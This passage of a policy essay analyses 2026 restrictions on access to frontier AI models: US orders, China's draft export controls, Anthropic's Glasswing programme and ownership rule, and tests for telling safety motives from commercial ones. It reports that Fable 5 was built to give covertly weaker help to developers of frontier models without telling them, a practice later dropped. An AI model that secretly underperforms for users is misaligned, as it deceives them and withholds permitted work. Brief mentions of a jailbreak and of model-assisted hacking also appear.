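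American developers' decision to keep their best models closed probably matters more than the June order. *Geopolitical Considerations*, published by the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, argued that if foreigners could download good American models, they might not want to spend the time and money to create their own, and developing countries might use fewer models from hostile states. At the time, many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries. By 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, so a foreign company that wanted its own copy of a model had a good reason to choose one of them, whatever it thought of the Chinese government.

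The US government has started to limit this substitute at home, ordering federal civilian agencies in October 2026 to stop using Chinese AI. China's Commerce Ministry called this a typical case of "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Four days earlier, the ministry had proposed its own AI export controls.

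### China's own restrictions

China had limited foreign AI long before that. Its internet filters block ChatGPT, and since August 2023 companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Alibaba also banned its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10 July. Anthropic's ownership rule already barred Alibaba from using the tool, and Anthropic had accused Alibaba of distillation a few weeks earlier.

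In 2026 Beijing began considering limits on foreign access to Chinese AI models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times in July, described a month of meetings between officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. They discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open, and whether to treat leaks of AI technology as a national security offence. Two sources said the officials were deeply worried that Washington would use Mythos against Chinese software. In May a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed tiered rules, with a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release or foreign use for the most sensitive models.

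The proposal that followed was milder. On 16 October, China's Commerce Ministry, 商务部 (2026), published a draft list of export controls that included 23 AI technologies, and invited comments until 15 November. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. AsiaOne reports that it also does not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps.

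荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explains the thresholds for large models. The core technology of a model would be restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold that the Biden administration chose for its control on weights.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

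Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. The limits apply to ERNIE 5.0, which is closed, but not to Kimi K3 or the open versions of Qwen, whose weights are already public. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but would be covered because of its ranking if it were not also exempt as an open model.

Under the draft, a bank in São Paulo could keep using ERNIE 5.0 over the internet and running its downloaded copy of DeepSeek, but Baidu would need permission to install ERNIE 5.0 on the bank's own servers. This is close to structured access, since foreigners may use the model while its weights stay in China. The US order of June 2026 went further by also cutting off foreigners' use of the models.

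The exemption for public technology leaves open how Beijing will treat unreleased models. The ministry promised simplified licences for open-source exports, which suggests that officials expect to see some releases in advance. Since 16 October companies have also had to register before they sell listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use or let a foreign owner take control. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes a social media account linked to state television, which said that companies "can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual". The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, so the draft had not stopped Chinese companies from publishing their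 best models. But officials can see from registrations which transfers are planned, and they could use the process to stop one.

American restrictions explain only part of this policy. Beijing was also reacting to the start-up Manus, which developed its AI agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to be bought by Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026 China ordered the parties to undo the deal, and the October draft covers that kind of change in ownership. The ministry also cited the danger of AI writing malicious software on its own. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes officials saying that the list targets no particular country, although an academic in the same article complained about states that restrict China's research while forcing it to hand over technology.

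### Whether restrictions defeat themselves

Chicago Policy Review argues that overly broad or unpredictable restrictions may speed up the development of the alternatives they are meant to prevent. American leverage depends on foreign demand for American models, and every shutdown gives foreign users a reason to look for alternatives. Once they switch, Washington can no longer threaten to cut off their access, and the American provider can no longer see how they use AI. Chatham House also doubts that tighter controls can fully stop valuable technology from spreading.

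A defender of restrictions can reply that the delay is useful even if those excluded eventually build an expensive substitute. Europe had no satellite navigation system of its own during the almost 18 years between Galileo's proposal and its first service. Weak export encryption may have let American intelligence read foreign messages for years, though outsiders can't judge how useful that was. Chip controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Chinese developers, as AsiaOne notes, even though the Chinese companies keep finding workarounds.

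This reply is most convincing for China. The Chinese government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, so it would have funded its own models anyway, and new restrictions add fairly little to its motive for doing so. A delay of a few months can also be worthwhile if the Chinese military would otherwise use the capability against American networks.

The case for delaying access is much less convincing for allies. The United States gains no security by keeping a German hospital a few months behind, unless there is a real risk that the hospital would pass the model on. The hospital may also find a substitute quickly and at little expense, because it can download a Chinese model in an afternoon. That model would be some months behind the best closed ones but good enough for most hospital work, and anyone can remove its safeguards. Chicago Policy Review doubts that Europe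 would benefit from turning to China more broadly, because it expects dependence on China to be deeper and harder to contest than dependence on the United States.

It proposes a published agreement with allies on what determines their level of access, when Washington may restrict it, and how much protection they have against a sudden cut-off. In return, allies would report incidents, meet common security standards and limit who else gets the models. For the Frankfurt bank in the earlier example, a promise that cut the perceived risk of a shutdown from 20% to 10% would make the second model a bad purchase again. But the bank would have to believe the promise, and the June order makes that harder.

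## Telling safety reasons from commercial and strategic ones

The Frankfurt bank would find a restriction easier to accept if it could tell that the aim was to stop attacks and not to favour American firms. The official explanation is little help, because a company will announce that its model is dangerous whether it wants to stop hackers or keep its prices high.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks a company is equally likely to have restricted a model for safety or for profit. If every safety-minded company gives safety as its reason, and nine in ten profit-minded companies do too, hearing that reason should raise the observer's estimate that the motive is safety only from 50% to 53%. Suppose also that half of the safety-minded companies would accept a large loss to keep the restriction, but only one in ten of the profit-minded ones would. Seeing a company accept such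 a loss should raise the estimate from 50% to 83%.

A company's sincere belief in its safety reasons doesn't rule out commercial ones. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter Stratechery, argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's safety explanations persuade people because the company believes them, and that they also happen to suit its business.

Governments can also avoid scrutiny through what RUSI calls "securitisation", which means presenting an issue as a threat so urgent that a small group may decide it outside ordinary politics. Officials who invoke national security can usually keep their evidence secret, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026.

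### Six tests

Six questions about what a restriction does can be answered at least partly from public facts:

1. Does it follow measured capability? A rule against misuse should rest on evidence of what a model can do, and should leave harmless models alone.
2. Does it treat equally capable models alike? An attacker can use either of two equally good models, so restricting only one suggests favouritism, a grudge or an oversight.
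3. Does it admit legitimate users from the restricted group? Misuse prevention gives no reason to exclude a Beijing hospital that can show what it is doing, but strategic denial does.
4. Does it end once others offer the capability? From then on it prevents little misuse, so whoever keeps it probably has another reason.
5. Are the criteria and appeals published? Outsiders can then check the other answers, and rejected applicants can get mistakes corrected.
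6. Does the party imposing it bear a cost? A company that loses money on a restriction probably has some motive besides profit, though it may be a strategic one.

A "yes" generally suggests that the restriction is meant to prevent misuse, but a "no" does not prove bad faith. Officials in a hurry write crude rules, and a crude rule written for safety can exclude the same people as one written for strategic reasons.

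| Case | Follows capability | Treats equal models alike | Admits legitimate users | Ends when others catch up | Published criteria and appeals | Cost to the party imposing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's staged release | Partly | No comparison | A few | Yes | Partly | Little |
| Anthropic's ownership rule | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | Large |
| Project Glasswing | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Not at first | Disputed |
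| Diffusion Rule | Partly | Partly | Partly | For weights only | Partly | Little |
| June 2026 order | Disputed | Mostly not | No | Unclear | No | Some |
| US-first testing | Unclear | Apparently | Only later | No | No | Some |

### Where the evidence is mixed

OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 holds up fairly well as a decision made for safety reasons, but it was an easy case because OpenAI was not selling the model and lost little by waiting. OpenAI explained its reasoning publicly but offered no way to appeal, and it ended the delay on its own schedule rather than because others had caught up.

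The ownership rule looks most like strategic denial. It covers every Anthropic model, from the weakest to the strongest, whatever the customer does, and it treats equally capable models alike only because it covers them all. Anthropic argues that Beijing can compel any Chinese-owned company to cooperate. That is a serious reason not to examine applicants one by one, but it doesn't explain the ban on weak models, since a Chinese intelligence service can download better ones.

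The evidence on capability is strongest for Glasswing. Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview because of the model's "large increase in capabilities" in the system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Test results from Britain's AISI, cited by Mosk, support this. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises that no model could solve a year earlier. It also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in three of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the test network. But Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous models, had not required it to withhold the model. The decision was therefore a judgement that outsiders could not check against a rule.

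Only some of Glasswing's limits ended when others caught up. After GLM-5.3's weights came out in August, Anthropic let the public version of its model search for software flaws, but it still vets people who want to write exploits. The vetting is reasonable if Anthropic's newer models write exploits better than any model people can download. The programme also admitted more legitimate users over time, first organisations abroad and later individuals, but never Chinese firms.

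The Diffusion Rule set an unusually good end point for its control on model weights. It exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so the control on a closed model would end once a stronger open model was available. The rule's caps on chips had no built-in end. Because it also exempted open-weight models, the rule did not treat equally capable models alike. Most of the burden would have fallen on chipmakers and foreign buyers, not on the government.

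The June order is harder to judge because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were very capable, but the jailbreak that prompted the order produced nothing that weaker models could not also produce. The R Street Institute objects that the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government did not act against. Officials could reply that GPT-5.5 was less capable at hacking overall. Two weeks later they did act on the stronger GPT-5.6, though only with a request.

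It is also unclear why the order ended. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the government could not easily sustain it while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. But those capabilities were already available when the order began. The changes during the 18 days were Anthropic's new classifier and its promises to the government, which fit another possible aim of the order, to make developers cooperate. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, observes that the controls turned voluntary review into required oversight.

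US-first testing may be a reasonable security measure with a bad side effect. The White House asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to wait, so it does not seem to have singled out one company, and Britain's testers could get the models later. But when they got access depended on when US agencies finished, not on how dangerous each model was. The delay also hurts Washington, which loses AISI's early findings.

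### What a company gains by restricting a model

The most obvious commercial reason to limit access to a new model is a shortage of computing power. A company with too few chips has to choose which customers to serve. In Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, published a week after Glasswing began, Thompson argued that Anthropic was already short of capacity for its existing models. Opening Mythos to subscribers who pay a flat monthly fee would have made the shortage much worse. According to Tunguz's *Jevons to Veblen*, Anthropic had described the model as "very expensive to serve" in a leaked draft.

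US officials had the same suspicion. That spring Anthropic proposed adding about 70 companies to Glasswing, and the White House objected. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that officials believed Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that they also had security concerns. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Compute is not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

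Anthropic's wish to add members supports that reply, but 70 companies need far less capacity than the general public, so the episode does not show that it had enough capacity for an open launch in April. It did have enough by June, when it put Fable 5 on general sale, so either the shortage eased quickly or it had not been the main reason for the restriction.

Limiting access also protects a model from distillation. Thompson expects open models to be the leading laboratories' main long-run competitors. Distillation helps those models keep up, so a company that prevents it can charge more. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gives a safety reason as well, arguing that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks. The commercial and safety reasons can both be true, but they would lead a company to protect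 different things. A company worried only about weapons would concentrate on answers that help people make them. The campaigns Anthropic described in February targeted coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, which are the skills customers pay for. Anthropic argues that foreign laboratories can pass such general skills on to military and surveillance agencies, but that is more a reason for strategic denial than for preventing misuse by anyone at all.

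A contract can restrict competition more directly. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models, and the company added a technical limit when it launched Fable 5. According to the system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Fable would give less effective help to people developing frontier language models, without telling them. Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It said it was worried that faster progress would help other developers build equally risky systems, possibly without equally good safeguards.

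Willison (2026) notes in *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5* that researchers were outraged and Anthropic soon dropped the secrecy. Fable now passes such requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Thompson concluded that Anthropic thinks nobody else should build frontier models. His claim goes further than the system card, in which Anthropic expressed uncertainty about how severe the risk was. But the limit favoured Anthropic in a way that the biology and cybersecurity filters do not. A biology filter protects people from anyone who misuses the model, whereas this limit protected them only if Anthropic's rivals are less careful than Anthropic.

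Warning that a model is dangerous is also good advertising for it. Thompson compares Anthropic to the boy who cried wolf, but points out that in the story the wolf does come. The AISI results show that the warning about Mythos Preview was not invented. Suspicion returned two months later, when Anthropic began selling a class of model it had first considered too dangerous to release (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*). Anthropic said it had built better safeguards in the meantime, and its own hacking tests support that.

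Selective access also benefits the companies selected. Glasswing's partners could repair their products before competitors could and tell customers they had been chosen. Anthropic had recently made deals for more computing capacity with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, all of which were launch partners. A list based purely on safety would probably have included these three too, because many other companies depend on their products, even though their selection looks like a favour to suppliers.

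Anthropic also gained influence in Washington. In April Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos even though the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. By May the White House was trying to repair relations with Anthropic because it needed the model. Government work can also be lucrative. According to Chicago Policy Review, the Pentagon has awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

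Thompson's prediction that Anthropic would eventually train its models on the prompts it began storing for safety monitoring has held up less well. Within three months, Anthropic was offering business customers a system that keeps the records in storage the customers control, which would be odd if the company mainly wanted the data.

The companies' best answer to suspicions about profit is the revenue they have given up. An Anthropic executive said the ownership rule would affect revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Five months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company had forgone "several hundred million dollars" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Nobody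 outside the company can check either figure. Amodei cited the sum during a dispute with the Pentagon to show that Anthropic had defended America's lead in AI, so giving up the revenue also helped the company argue its case.

### Cutting users off and watching them

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain how a state can benefit from a network that businesses built for their own reasons. Networks tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers join where most of the others already are. A government with authority over a hub can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as a bargaining advantage over others in the network.

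Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. A group of European and American banks created it in the 1970s, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by the bank now called Citibank. By 2016 it connected about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. It is based in Belgium. If the United States and its European allies agree, they can use it to watch payments and to shut countries out.

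A country that controls a hub also needs suitable laws and agencies at home to use that control. Much of the internet's traffic passes through the United States, so the US government could collect information from it. But when Farrell and Newman wrote, the government lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other countries be cut off.

With AI models, what a government can do depends on how people get access:

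| How people use the model | Can the government in charge of the provider cut them off? | Can it watch them? |
|---|---|---|
| Over the internet, with the provider keeping records | Yes, if its law allows | Yes, if it can obtain the records |
| Over the internet, with records in storage the customer controls | Yes, if its law allows | Less easily |
| On the customer's own servers, under a private contract | From updates and new versions, but not from the copy | Only if the software reports back |
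| From published weights on their own computers | No | No |

The June order showed that Washington could cut foreigners off from a hosted model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* compares this power to China's control of magnets and Iran's position on the Strait of Hormuz. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the shutdown "something that can happen with overreliance on certain models", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). But the order's legal basis was doubtful, so the United States' position with AI models may be similar to the one Farrell and Newman described for the internet. The Remote Access Security Act would provide clearer authority.

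Anthropic's detection of a distillation campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax shows how much a provider can see. Anthropic found the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, it saw MiniMax move nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In effect, an American company was watching a Chinese competitor develop a product. Anthropic shared technical details of such campaigns with the authorities. That is very different from letting officials read ordinary customers' prompts, but a government that wanted those prompts could ask the provider for them.

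Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor the people who run them or cut them off, so a government can't do so through the developer either. The same is true of Chinese models. The Chinese government could, through Moonshot, monitor or cut off a company in Lagos that uses Kimi on Moonshot's own service, but not if the company downloaded the weights.

AI models are also weaker hubs than SWIFT. A bank can leave SWIFT only if the banks it deals with leave too, but it can change its AI model on its own. Farrell and Newman expected their theory to apply poorly to goods that have many suppliers and need no shared network. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to a Lawfare article. OpenRouter's customers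 are unusually willing to switch, so the figure overstates the change in the wider market, but it does show that switching is practical. The threat of cutting users off is therefore strongest for the newest closed models, and it weakens as open models catch up.

### For and against mixed motives

A restriction that serves national advantage may still be a good safety measure. The strongest argument for this is that a hostile military is also a potential misuser, and a more capable one than any criminal gang. Anthropic reported, in an account RUSI cites, that a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. A rule that kept the model from that group would have both served American interests and prevented misuse. Chicago Policy Review adds that when two rivals are close to equal, one that releases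 a capability to the whole world can strengthen the other, even if everyone benefits.

A lead can also give a developer time for safety work. A developer that is three months ahead can spend one month on testing and still launch first. If its nearest rival is only a week behind, it would lose the lead by testing for a month, so it will be tempted to skip the tests. On this view, controls that hold back a less careful competitor make everyone safer, provided the leader uses the time well. The two months between Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are an encouraging example, because by the end of them the company had safeguards that worked in its own tests.

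A lead that is supposed to make room for safety checks can just as easily become a reason not to slow down for them. In May 2026 President Trump delayed the order on voluntary government testing because, according to Axios, he did not want to threaten America's lead over China.

The same reasoning can justify any advantage. BIS wrote in the Diffusion Rule that US security requires technological leadership. If leadership is security, then limiting Poland's chips, refusing a weak model to a Shanghai firm and testing before the British all count as security measures, and no evidence could show otherwise. China can make the same argument for its own controls. A defender of mixed motives must therefore name the harm a restriction prevents and explain why a narrower restriction would not prevent it. The case against the Chinese state group easily passes that test, but the case for refusing every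 Claude model to a Chinese-owned maker of dental software passes only if one accepts that Beijing could put even that access to harmful use.

Denying access may not even preserve the lead over China. The Lawfare article accepts that controlling a model as capable as Mythos could be justified, but argues that three years of tightening chip controls did not open a lasting gap with China and may have made the gap narrow faster. Nobody knows how large the gap would be without those controls.

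The most serious objection is that a restriction aimed at a rival can leave ordinary people less protected. Mosk lists the Russian security software company Kaspersky among the excluded firms, along with Huawei and Lenovo. Keeping Mythos from these firms denies their governments a hacking tool, but it also leaves their customers exposed to flaws the model might have found. R Street makes a similar point about the June order, quoting a researcher who called it an "own goal" for defence.

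One could try to separate safety reasons from commercial and strategic ones by supposing that Anthropic's only aim was to prevent misuse. It could then consider letting a Chinese router maker check its own code with Claude Security, a scanning service that doesn't give customers control of Mythos. But under China's two-day reporting rule, a ministry in Beijing could learn of a flaw before the maker had fixed it. The offer would then make the router's users safer only if the patch reached them before the ministry, or anyone it told, used the flaw.
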